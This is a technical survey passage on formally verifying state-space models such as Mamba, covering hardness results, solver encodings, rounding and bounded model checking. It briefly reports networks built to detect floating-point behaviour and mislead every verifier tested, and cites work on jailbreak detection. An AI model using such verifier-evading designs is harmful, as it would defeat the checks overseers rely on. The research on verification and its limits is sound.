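R(θ) rotates a pair by the angle θ. A 1 turns the pair by half a circle, which flips its sign, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Starting from (1,0), the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives the first coordinate the values −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final −1 means the number of 1s is odd. A Mamba-2 layer at a fixed width cannot compute this parity, because its state must settle on a row of 1s. In tests on modular arithmetic, Mamba-3 was nearly perfect, while Mamba-2, and Mamba-3 without the rotation, did no better than guessing. The shrinking factor is always below 1, so in exact arithmetic the pair would shrink toward (0,0) over a long input. At a fixed width, a factor close enough to 1 can round to 1, which stops the shrinking.

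*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) reports more generally that, at finite precision, gated models with complex values can simulate every automaton whose state changes form a solvable group, one that can be broken down into commutative steps. The group of all rearrangements of four objects is solvable, but the group for five objects is not. The number of layers grows with the complexity of the group.

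The extra power does not put satisfiability for Mamba-3 in a harder complexity class. The hidden state still has a fixed number of bits, so satisfiability at a fixed width is in PSPACE as long as the rounding of every operation is specified. With all angles set to zero, the layer updates its state much like an ordinary gated SSM. The PSPACE-hardness proof then also applies if α_t can round to exactly 0 and exactly 1, a condition that Mamba-2 must also meet.

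## What worst-case results say about a trained model

The theorems on the undecidability and intractability of verifying state-space models (SSMs) do not by themselves show that a particular model cannot be verified. That conclusion assumes that the theorems need no unproved conjecture, that trained models resemble the models in the proofs, and that proving something about one model takes a method that works for all of them.

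### Which barriers rest on unproved assumptions

| Hardness result | What it rules out | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable: SSMs with unlimited input length and growing precision | An algorithm that is always right and always stops | None |
| EXPSPACE-hard: transformers that attend to one position | Polynomial time | None |
| PSPACE-hard: gated SSMs and RNNs at a fixed bit-width | Polynomial time | P ≠ PSPACE |
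| NP-hard: SSMs and RNNs with a length limit in unary, feed-forward ReLU networks | Polynomial time | P ≠ NP |

The undecidability results need no unproven assumption because they follow from the undecidability of the halting problem. The time bound for EXPSPACE-hard problems needs none either. The space hierarchy theorem of 1965 proves that computers can solve more problems when they have more memory. Some problems in EXPSPACE therefore need exponential memory, and filling that much memory takes exponential time. Every EXPSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as these. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that the problem takes double exponential time for their transformers, but only under standard assumptions that nobody has proved.

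No one has proved that P ≠ PSPACE. If the two were equal, a polynomial-time algorithm could decide whether a gated SSM with six-bit numbers accepts at least one input, but few researchers expect this. P ≠ PSPACE is the safer of the two assumptions in the table, because it follows from P ≠ NP (NP lies inside PSPACE) and could be true even if P = NP.

P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, but not an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps. For n = 100, 2^√n is 1,024, while 2^n is about 10^30. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that any complete verifier for ReLU networks must, in the worst case, take time exponential in the number of units whose on/off state is unclear. NP-hardness alone doesn't establish this; a proof also needs an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, and the usual one turned out to be false in October 2026.

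### The refuted hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It holds that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations within a day or so of each other. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, up to a polynomial factor, as

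2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

This covers formulas with any fixed number of variables per clause, and the algorithm also counts the solutions. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the other algorithm without human input. Within a month, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The factor log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0, but the factor shrinks very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would still equal n at 65,536 variables. It would drop to n/2 at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77.

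Some results on neural network verification assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of regions of its input space, so a verifier can solve a linear program on each region. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units and two inputs has at most 5,051 regions, although 100 units have 2^100 on/off patterns. With 20 inputs, the maximum is above 10^20. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) put the time for this method at about n^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers, n units per hidden layer and d inputs, and asked whether the number of inputs has to appear in the exponent.

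They proved that the problem is W[1]-hard, so no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of n unless the classes FPT and W[1] coincide, which is the counterpart of P = NP for problems with a parameter. Assuming ETH, they also showed that going through the regions is essentially optimal. The W[1]-hardness and NP-hardness proofs do not use ETH and still stand. The optimality claim has lost its support but may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

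The difference matters for recurrent models because unrolling multiplies the number of inputs. A controller that reads two sensors has 20 inputs after ten steps.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) also shows that, under ETH, no algorithm that runs in time 2^o(n^c), for a certain constant c, can estimate the robustness of a network with n hidden units to within a factor of about ln n. This bound would be fairly easy to repair, because the new algorithm is consistent with the assumption that 3-SAT needs time 2^(n^0.99), which should give a bound of the same form with a smaller c.

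### Why a faster 3-SAT algorithm need not speed up verification

The new 3-SAT algorithm need not speed up verification under a length limit, even though every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT. The translation adds variables, and the algorithm's running time depends on how many there are. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that the algorithm brings nothing new for Subset Sum or Traveling Salesman for this reason. Bringing every problem in NP below exponential time would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, far fewer than the new bound allows.

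The same thing happens with neural networks. For a feed-forward network with 50 ReLU units that have 50 inputs each, a complete verifier that tries every on/off pattern solves at most 2^50 linear programs. A 3-SAT formula for the same network has to describe the arithmetic bit by bit. Even if 8-bit numbers are enough, which is optimistic for exact arithmetic, multiplying one by a fixed 8-bit weight means adding shifted copies of it. This takes dozens of one-bit additions, each with new variables for its sum and carry. The network has 2,500 weights, so the formula has well over 100,000 variables. With a hidden constant of 1, as before, the new bound is above 2^99,000.

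Almost all of these variables are redundant because the network's input determines them, but they still count toward the bound. The bound would improve on the plain case split only if the formula had hardly more variables than the network has undecided units.

The same problem affects sequence models. Fortnow mentions that, as a consequence of the algorithm that avoids 3-SAT, a deterministic program can simulate any guess-and-check computation of T steps in slightly less than 2^T time. A guess-and-check search for a violating input of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has to guess about 1,600 bits and then run the model. Running even a small model on 100 tokens takes more than a million steps, so T is more than a million. Trying every input is infeasible, but it would still take far less time than this bound allows.

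For gated SSMs at a fixed bit-width with no length limit, there is probably no efficient translation into 3-SAT, since one would imply that NP equals PSPACE. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who had long doubted ETH, told AFP that the refutation of ETH is "still a theoretical result" but opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

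### Do the hard cases survive small changes to the weights?

The hardness proofs use models with carefully chosen weights. The model that checks runs of a Minsky machine needs a gate of exactly 1, and the feed-forward networks that encode 3-SAT need their terms to cancel exactly. Training is noisy and would hardly ever produce such values. If the hard cases depended on exact values, a little random noise would destroy them, and verification might be easy for almost every network near a hard one.

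The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on some contrived problems, but it is fast on average once small random noise is added to the data. Smoothed analysis studies average running time under this kind of noise. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a negative result for feed-forward networks. An adversary picks a network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise. If some complete and sound verifier were fast on average for every network the adversary could pick, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few researchers believe. The result holds even for one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−11), or about 0.0005.

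The proof gives the hard networks a margin that grows with their size. It starts from a theorem of Johan Håstad: it is NP-hard to tell a satisfiable 3-SAT formula from one in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian turns a formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLU units per clause (plus one idle unit for technical reasons) whose highest output on the unit box is exactly

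(m − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates. With 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if it is one of the bad ones. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 190, so the margin is 10 on either side. By Soltanalian's estimate of how much each weight can affect the output, noise of 0.0005 on all of them shifts the output by 5.4 or less on average, and the chance that it changes the right answer is below e^(−75).

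Ordinary NP-hardness proofs lack such a margin, because a single violated clause is enough to separate "yes" from "no". In a numerical comparison, Soltanalian enlarged two families of networks 128-fold. The noise the estimate could tolerate stayed at about 0.0011 in the family whose margin grew with size, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 in the family with a single defect.

So fragility is not a general reason to expect verification to be easy. But the adversary still chooses the starting network, and Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem does not predict running times on trained networks. It also does not rule out fast algorithms for networks with few undecided units, or for networks that training has given a large margin.

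No comparable theorem seems to exist for recurrent models, and the constructions behind the earlier results differ in how sensitive they are to noise. If noise lowers the gate of the Minsky counter from 1 to 0.9995, the counter loses half its value in about 1,400 steps, and the model can no longer check long runs. Noise of this size doesn't affect the fixed-width construction if representable numbers are 1/16 apart, because the hardware rounds 0.9995 back to 1 before the model runs.

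### What verifiers achieve on trained networks

Complete verifiers settle questions about trained networks far too large for a case split over all units. In the 2025 verification competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, seven tools were ranked, each running on rented machines with at most one graphics card. The questions in one benchmark could take up to six hours in total, for example 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each. Four of the seven tools entered a benchmark named after VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though they did not necessarily settle every question in it.

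Progress has been quick. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, listed complete methods as reaching networks for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Only methods that sometimes answer "unknown", or whose guarantees have a small probability of error, handled larger networks. α,β-CROWN, the 2025 competition winner, combines fast bounds on each unit with case splits. Its team reports that a new way of discarding parts of the search more than halved the size of some hard problems and the time needed to solve them.

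These results are possible because a robustness question covers only a small neighbourhood of one image, where most units never switch. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x − 3) outputs 0 for every x between 0 and 1, so the verifier need not consider its active and inactive cases separately. The amount of computation depends on the number of units that can still switch, which may be tiny even in a huge network. The two properties of sequence models from the first section are not restricted to a small neighbourhood. "No input containing a suspicious symbol gets through", for instance, covers every text, and far more units are likely to switch across all texts.

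Restricting the architecture doesn't remove the worst cases either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, and this holds for any input region that is not completely flat.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Li and colleagues say ordinary networks are hard to verify because methods either run for a very long time or give useless bounds. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards good bounds usually produces networks with high certified robustness. The worst-case theorems still hold, since this only changes which model training produces. Li and colleagues also note that approximate answers are hard to compute in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always certify even a fixed fraction of the distance within which a network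 is truly robust.

There is much less evidence about recurrent models. Kaulen and colleagues list recurrent networks among the architectures that α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT support, but none of the benchmarks that the teams name appears to contain one. Training does sometimes produce weights that track a state exactly. For instance, Mamba-3 scores almost perfectly on modular arithmetic, which requires tracking a state over many steps, as the models in the hardness proofs do.

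A trained gate can also make verification easier. This is simple to check in the first layer, where the gate depends only on the current token, so a program can compute it for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the state starts at 0, no gate value exceeds 0.9, and no token adds more than 1 to any coordinate. Then no coordinate ever exceeds 10 in size, and two texts with the same last 100 tokens lead to states that differ by at most 20 · 0.9^100, or about 0.0005, in each coordinate. If a property of that layer holds with a larger margin than this, it depends only on the last 100 tokens, so the unlimited input length no longer matters. There are still far too many texts of 100 tokens to test one by one. In higher layers, the gate depends on the output of the layer below, so a verifier has to bound it over all the values that output can take. A model that needs long memory will also tend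 to have some gates close to 1, where this argument gives only weak bounds.

### A proof about one model

The safety of any single model is decidable, because either the program that always prints "safe" or the program that always prints "violated" gives the right answer, though it may be hard to know which. Some safe models have no proof of safety in a given proof system, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular trained model is one of them. With fixed-width arithmetic, every safe model has a proof, since one can list all the states it reaches. For a single model, the important questions are how long its shortest proof is and whether anyone can find it.

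Suppose a model reads ten symbols, each 0 or 1, and computes a score by adding a number for each of the nine neighbouring pairs: 1 for 00, −1 for 01, 3 for 10 and 1 for 11. We want to prove that the score is always positive. One way is to compute the score of all 1,024 words, which gives a minimum of 7. A much shorter argument uses only the fact that no pair contributes less than −1, so the score is at least −9. That bound is too loose to prove the claim. A third proof uses the fact that the pair ab contributes 1 + 2(a − b). When the pairs are added, every symbol except the first and last cancels, so the score is 9 + 2(x_1 − x_10), which is at least 7. This proof is short and gives the exact minimum, but it requires understanding how the model works.

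Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often each model is right. Such a bound is a weaker claim than safety because it allows some wrong answers. Running a model on every input gives its exact accuracy, but this takes 16.8 million runs even for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. The researchers compared 102 computer-assisted proof strategies by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model's mechanism, and a more faithful account of that mechanism gave a tighter bound.

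The main obstacle they identified was noise in the weights. A trained model follows its mechanism only approximately, and the deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. A short proof has to use the worst-case bound for each deviation, and these bounds add up. In a recurrent model, such an error occurs at every step. If all gates stay below 0.9, an unexplained error of at most ε per step adds up to less than 10ε, however long the input is. With a gate of 1, the bound grows in proportion to the length, and on a long enough text it is too loose to prove anything about the output.

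## Encoding a model for an SMT solver

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula that contains arithmetic and decides whether some choice of values makes it true. To check a sequence model on inputs of limited length, one writes its computation as equations, adds the negated property, and gives the formula to the solver. If the solver returns "satisfiable", the values it found include an input that violates the property. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no input within the limit violates the property. Checking the property for every length requires repeated queries or an invariant.

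### Three steps of the small model

For the small model with gate 0.5 and a limit of 2 on its state, three steps give this formula, whose lines are all joined by "and":

h_0 = 0

h_1 = 0.5·h_0 + x_1

h_2 = 0.5·h_1 + x_2

h_3 = 0.5·h_2 + x_3

(x_1 = 0 or x_1 = 1) and (x_2 = 0 or x_2 = 1) and (x_3 = 0 or x_3 = 1)

h_1 ≥ 2 or h_2 ≥ 2 or h_3 ≥ 2

The first four lines copy the model, the fifth describes the allowed inputs, and the last is the negated property. Because the last line includes every step, the formula covers inputs of one, two and three items.

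The formula is unsatisfiable. Adding x_3 ≤ 1, x_2/2 ≤ 1/2 and x_1/4 ≤ 1/4 gives h_3 ≤ 1.75, which contradicts h_3 ≥ 2. Similar sums rule out h_1 ≥ 2 and h_2 ≥ 2. This argument holds for all x_t between 0 and 1, so the solver does not have to try 0 and 1 separately.

A ReLU unit with input b and output f becomes two cases:

(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0)

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, write the unit as "f = b exactly when b > 0, and f = 0 exactly when b ≤ 0". At b = 0, the second half forces f = 0, which makes f equal to b, but the first half allows that only when b > 0, so no value of f fits. Their theorems still hold, because the two cases above can replace this version. A verifier that used this version would exclude every input on which some unit receives exactly 0, possibly including the only violating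 one, and models that read one-hot vectors often produce exact zeros.

Tokens need one more device. For a vocabulary of m tokens, each step t gets m variables p_(t,1), …, p_(t,m), each 0 or 1, that add up to 1. If e_i is the vector for token i, the model's input at step t is

x_t = p_(t,1)·e_1 + … + p_(t,m)·e_m

With 50,000 tokens and 100 steps, that makes five million variables before the formula encodes any of the model's computation. The small model doesn't need these variables because its vocabulary has two symbols, and x_t itself records the choice.

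*MUC-G4* (2025) encodes feed-forward networks in the same way, with one variable for each hidden unit's value before the activation function and another for its value after.

### How the solver searches

Without the "or"s, the formula would be a linear program (a list of linear equations and inequalities), which a computer can solve quickly. To avoid listing every combination of cases, solvers leave some choices open, solve the resulting linear program, and split into cases only when they must.

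Suppose the property is that h_3 never lies between 1.3 and 1.45. The solver first lets each x_t take any value from 0 to 1 and finds x_1 = 0, x_2 = 0.6 and x_3 = 1, which gives h_3 = 1.3. Since 0.6 is not a legal input value, the solver splits on x_3. With x_3 = 0, h_3 is at most 0.75, so the property holds. With x_3 = 1, the same illegal solution is still possible, so the solver splits on x_2. Then h_3 is at least 1.5 with x_2 = 1 and at most 1.25 with x_2 = 0, so the property holds in both cases. The solver has now checked all eight inputs by solving five linear programs.

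*DeepCDCL* (2024) describes the usual procedure for ReLU networks. The verifier first computes bounds on each unit that are quick to compute and often show that the unit cannot switch. If the bounds do not prove the property, it solves a linear program, and if that fails too, it splits an undecided ReLU unit into its two cases. *DeepCDCL* adds a technique from logic solvers, which records each impossible combination of choices as a new constraint so that the solver never tries it again. In the example above, the first such constraint would be "x_3 is not 0".

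The order of the splits can decide whether the search finishes in time. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) looks for more units that have become fixed in the current branch, because each one removes a split. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the next unit.

Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, splits less readily. It extends the simplex method for linear programming and temporarily allows violations of ReLU constraints. If the current solution has b = 2 and f = 0 for some unit, Reluplex changes one of the two values to satisfy the constraint, and simplex then restores any equations this broke. Reluplex splits a unit only after repairing it several times. Katz and colleagues used it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each.

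Marabou is its successor. *Marabou 2.0: A Versatile Formal Analyzer of Neural Networks* (2024) lists solving times for individual queries, including sixteen from a family called "Alt. Loops". The seven unsatisfiable ones took 24 to 171 seconds, compared with 69 to 3,478 seconds for the earlier version. Six of the nine satisfiable ones took less than a second, and the slowest took 71 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the earlier version. The solver can stop as soon as it finds one violating input, but it must close every branch to show that a query is unsatisfiable.

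### The mixed-integer version

A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has no "or", so the encoding expresses the two cases of a ReLU unit with a variable a that is 0 or 1. If the verifier already knows that b lies between L and U, with L below 0 and U above 0, it can write

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ U·a, f ≤ b − L·(1 − a)

These constraints force f = b when a = 1 and f = 0 when a = 0. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, then branches on it, much as in the search above.

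In practice, the mixed-integer version differs in needing finite bounds L and U and in being able to maximise a quantity. If the bounds are loose, the first linear program gives almost no information. For the small model, maximising h_3 would give 1.75, which provides the safety margin as well as a yes or no.

Mixed-integer solvers usually calculate in floating point and treat a constraint as satisfied if it is off by no more than a small tolerance, often around one millionth. After 21 steps, the small model's state can be within one millionth of 2. From then on, such a solver may report a violation that exact arithmetic rules out.

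Hosseini and Lomuscio encode a recurrent network's constraints directly, without first building the unrolled network, but the resulting queries are often still too hard for any solver to finish. Hosseini and colleagues add tighter bounds and a splitting strategy that adapts to the problem.

### One Mamba step

Mamba makes the formula much harder to solve. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write the update of one state value as follows, for a layer that discretises exactly:

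Δ_t = softplus(z_t) = ln(1 + e^(z_t))

G_t = e^(−λ·Δ_t)

h_t = G_t·h_(t-1) + (1 − G_t)·B_t·u_t/λ

Here λ is a positive number fixed by training, and the layer computes z_t, B_t and u_t from its input. The timescale Δ_t is how much time the step represents, and G_t is the gate. The released Mamba code uses a slightly different input term.

With λ = 1 the first two lines collapse, because e^(−ln(1 + e^z)) is 1/(1 + e^z). At z_t = 0 the gate is then exactly 0.5, and if B_t·u_t equals 2·x_t, the cell is the small model again. Its formula was easy only because z_t and B_t stayed constant. When they vary, the parts of the step need different kinds of arithmetic:

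| Part of the step | What the formula needs | Can a solver always decide it over the real numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and input term that depend only on the current token | One linear update per token | Yes, with case splits and linear programs |
| G_t·h_(t-1) and B_t·u_t in higher layers | Products of two unknowns | Yes, but at much higher cost |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector | Division and a square root | Yes, as products with extra variables |
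| softplus, the gate's exponential, and the SiLU function elsewhere in the block | Exponentials | Nobody knows |

The first row shows how to avoid multiplying two unknowns in a simple gated model with one layer. The formula can list the gate for each token and include the constraint "if p_(t,i) = 1, then h_t = g_i·h_(t-1) + c_i", where g_i and c_i are constants, so each case is linear. In a standard Mamba block, the short convolution makes the gate depend on the last few tokens, so the number of cases is the vocabulary size raised to a small power. In higher layers, the gate can take far too many values to list, so the formula has to multiply two unknowns.

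Products of variables make the formula nonlinear, but it is still decidable. Alfred Tarski proved in 1951 that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logic. The requirement that a token variable p be 0 or 1 can also be written this way, as p² = p. However, the known algorithms are far slower than linear programming, and an unrolled model contains new products at every step.

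### Tarski's exponential problem

In the same work, Tarski asked whether the result still holds when formulas may also contain e^x, which is still an open question. The main partial answer came in 1996, when Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that the extended theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true (recounted in Berarducci and Gallinaro, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, 2026). The conjecture says that if n real numbers have no linear relation with rational coefficients, then at least n of the 2n numbers formed by them and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients links them. This would imply, for example, that no such equation links e and e^e. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) still proves its results only for fields in which the conjecture holds.

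Schanuel's conjecture matters for ties, where a program has to decide whether an expression built from exponentials is exactly zero. If the expression is not zero, computing enough digits will show this, but if it is zero, no finite number of digits can prove it, because a nonzero digit could still follow. If the conjecture is true, any such expression that equals zero does so for an algebraic reason, which a program could search for.

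Isac and colleagues proved that verifying certain feed-forward networks is decidable if and only if Tarski's extended theory is. Their networks combine ReLU, the sigmoid function σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x), tanh, and NLReLU, which computes ln(1 + ReLU(x)). One direction of the proof only requires rewriting these functions in the language of the extended theory. The constraint y = σ(x) becomes (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, and the other functions have similar translations, so an algorithm that decides the extended theory would also verify the networks.

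For the other direction, the proof has to express arbitrary exponential equations through network units. The key is the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1, take the input a that makes a sigmoid unit output x, the input b that makes a tanh unit output x, and the output c of an NLReLU unit that reads x. Then

a − 2b + c = ln x

For x = 0.5 the three values are 0, 0.549 and 0.405, and the result is −0.693, which is ln 0.5. Logarithms can then be used to write a·b = c for positive numbers as ln a + ln b = ln c, and to express exponentials. Isac and colleagues need NLReLU for this direction but hope to remove that requirement, since few networks use NLReLU.

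The easy direction of their theorem also applies to Mamba, although the theorem was not stated for it. Every Mamba step consists of polynomials and exponentials, so an algorithm for Tarski's theory would verify a Mamba model at any fixed length. The converse seems likely for models that read real numbers, such as sensor values, because a Mamba block contains both products and exponentials.

The open question is narrower for models that read tokens, because a length limit leaves finitely many inputs, and for each one the verifier only has to compare one number with a threshold. Computing more digits settles the comparison unless the two are exactly equal. Alsmann and Lange say that their upper bounds on complexity hold for any non-linear function used in practice. For exponentials with unlimited precision, this assumes that a program can decide whether the two numbers are equal. The problem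 does not arise with fixed-width arithmetic.

### What each way out guarantees

A verifier can replace the smooth functions, tolerate a small error, or describe the computer's own arithmetic bit by bit. The choice determines what an answer says about the deployed model:

| Formula | When "unsatisfiable" proves the deployed model safe | When "satisfiable" is a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth functions replaced by line segments | Only if the formula allows for the replacement error and for rounding | Only if the deployed model also fails on that input |
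| Exact functions, solved up to a tolerance | Only if the formula allows for rounding | Only if the deployed model also fails on that input |
| Bit-exact arithmetic | If the formula matches every operation, its order and the mathematical library | Under the same condition |

The last column is less worrying than the middle one, because anyone can run the deployed model on the reported input. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated two sets of competition networks into C programs that use 32-bit numbers. Other verifiers, working with real numbers, had reported violations of 208 properties. For 206 of them, the reported input also broke the property in the C program. Manino and colleagues had no such check for the properties reported safe, so they had to trust those verdicts.

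### Replacing curves with line segments

A chain of straight segments turns a smooth function into a list of linear cases, just like ReLU with more pieces. Take the gate 1/(1 + e^z) for z between −4 and 4. Eight segments of width 1 are off by at most 0.012, and an error of at most 0.0001 takes 88 segments. A product of two unknowns can use the same trick, because

G·h = ((G + h)² − (G − h)²)/4

and each square is a curve in one variable. Every gate at every step gets its own list of cases, so precision is expensive.

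If the formula is built from the segments alone, an unsatisfiable result proves the property only for the replacement. To extend the guarantee to the original model, the formula must allow the gate to take any value within 0.012 of the segments. The solver may then choose the worst error at each step, so some of the violations it finds will be spurious.

*Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) applies the general-purpose solver Z3 to small Fourier neural operators, networks that predict the solutions of physical equations on a grid. With an exact encoding, Z3 proved that the output stays positive for two linear models and found a violation of mass conservation in every model tested, but it ran out of time on positivity proofs for models with ReLU units. A simplified "frozen" encoding reached 64 grid points and wider models, but it is not sound for the original model. A production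 model with at least 128 grid points and 32 channels would involve matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 or larger, which are far too large for the exact encoding.

Choosing the pieces during the search takes less computation than fixing them in advance. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) encloses each curve between two straight lines and cuts its range in two only where the enclosure is too loose to settle the property. The method looks up good places to cut in a table computed once per model. It also handles the products inside LSTMs, recurrent networks whose gates multiply the state as Mamba's do, by cutting the range of either factor. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, it raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. One cut splits a ReLU into two linear pieces, but a piece of a smooth curve is still curved,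 so the cutting may never end if the margin is zero.

### Solving up to a tolerance

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed in 2012 to accept a small error instead of replacing the functions. Their solvers return either "unsatisfiable", which is exact, or "satisfiable up to δ", which means only that the formula becomes true if every constraint may be off by up to δ. When the variables have bounded ranges, this problem is decidable even with exponentials, because the solver no longer has to determine whether two values are exactly equal.

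The tolerance also makes the problem easier in terms of computational complexity. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any property made of linear inequalities into the question of whether one output can reach 0. For example, they combine the conditions y ≥ 0 and y' ≥ 0 into the single output −ReLU(−y) − ReLU(−y'), which is 0 when both hold and negative otherwise. By an earlier result they cite, the tolerant version of this question is NP-complete for activation functions of limited steepness, including the sigmoid, while it is an open problem whether the exact version is decidable for networks with sigmoids.

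On the small model with a limit of 2 and δ = 0.001, the solver may answer "satisfiable up to δ" from step 11 at the latest, although the exact state never reaches the limit. Reducing δ only delays this by a few steps.

An exact "unsatisfiable" still concerns real numbers, and the small model shows that rounding can overturn it. Adding slack to the formula repairs this. With three fractional bits, each rounding changes a value by at most 1/16, so one can replace each equation by

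0.5·h_(t-1) + x_t − 1/16 ≤ h_t ≤ 0.5·h_(t-1) + x_t + 1/16

Every run of the rounded model satisfies these inequalities. The largest state they allow is 1.992 after four steps and 2.059 after five. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable up to step 4, which proves the rounded model safe for four steps. It is satisfiable at step 5, and the rounded model does fail there. Slack will seldom be this accurate, because many roundings feed into one another in a trained model, and the solver may combine their worst cases even if no actual run does.

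### Formulas for the computer's own arithmetic

A bit-exact formula describes every number as a string of bits and every operation as the hardware performs it. Questions in this form are always decidable, even when they involve exponentials. The answer can differ from the one over the reals, even for a function as simple as SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). Over the reals, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues report that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x, so a proof over the reals that it never decreases does not hold on the computer.

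The resulting formula is very large. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers means multiplying their 24-bit significands, which takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products that the formula must then add up. In the small Mamba with 4,096 state values, updating each value takes at least two multiplications. That makes about 4.7 million one-bit products per token, or 470 million for a text of 100 tokens, without counting the exponentials.

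Manino and colleagues measured how well current tools handle such formulas. They wrote 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight software verifiers on them with 900 seconds of computing time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. The programs include recurrent networks with 4 to 64 units. On average, a verifier gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. By contrast, verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic can handle robustness questions about some networks with over a million units.

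The wrong verdicts show that even a bit-exact method depends on a correct tool. Exponentials add another difficulty, because the C standard leaves their exact results to the library. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for such functions, but they did no better. For Mamba, the formula would have to include the code for the particular exponential that the deployed model calls. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) similarly translates a trained PyTorch graph neural network into C for the checker ESBMC, and reports that the formula grows rapidly with hidden-layer width.

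Encoding a model over the reals and ignoring rounding is risky if someone else supplied the model. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of the floating-point operations and change their behaviour in response. These networks could mislead every verifier they tested, including ones whose bounds on the exact output are correct.

### No trained Mamba yet

Nobody appears to have published an SMT or mixed-integer verification of a trained Mamba-type model. Alsmann and Lange wrote in 2025 that formal verification of SSMs was largely unexplored. The closest work since then, by Humphries and Midgley, uses intervals instead of a solver to compute bounds for two small Mamba models trained on stock-market order data. They checked part of their mathematics, though not the main theorem, with the proof assistant Isabelle.

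*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a classifier with a time-invariant SSM by tracking one interval for each state coordinate. These intervals are sound but not exact in general, although the paper argues that they are exact because the system is linear. Suppose two coordinates store the same input u, which lies between −δ and δ, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −2δ to 2δ because they treat the coordinates as independent. A linear program over the same model returns exactly 0, since both coordinates equal the same variable u.

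## Bounded model checking and inductive invariants

Bounded model checking searches exhaustively for violations on runs of at most k steps, where the user picks k. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, a survey of the software verifier of that name, date the method to 1999. Earlier model checkers tried to explore every state of a system, which large systems made impossible. A bounded model checker gives a solver this formula instead:

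Init(s_0) and Step(s_0, s_1) and … and Step(s_(k−1), s_k) and (Bad(s_0) or … or Bad(s_k))

Init(s) means that s is a starting state, Step(s, s') means that some allowed input takes the model from s to s', and Bad(s) means that s violates the property. For a recurrent or state-space model, s is the hidden state and Step contains the update equations. The three-step formula in the previous section is the case k = 3.

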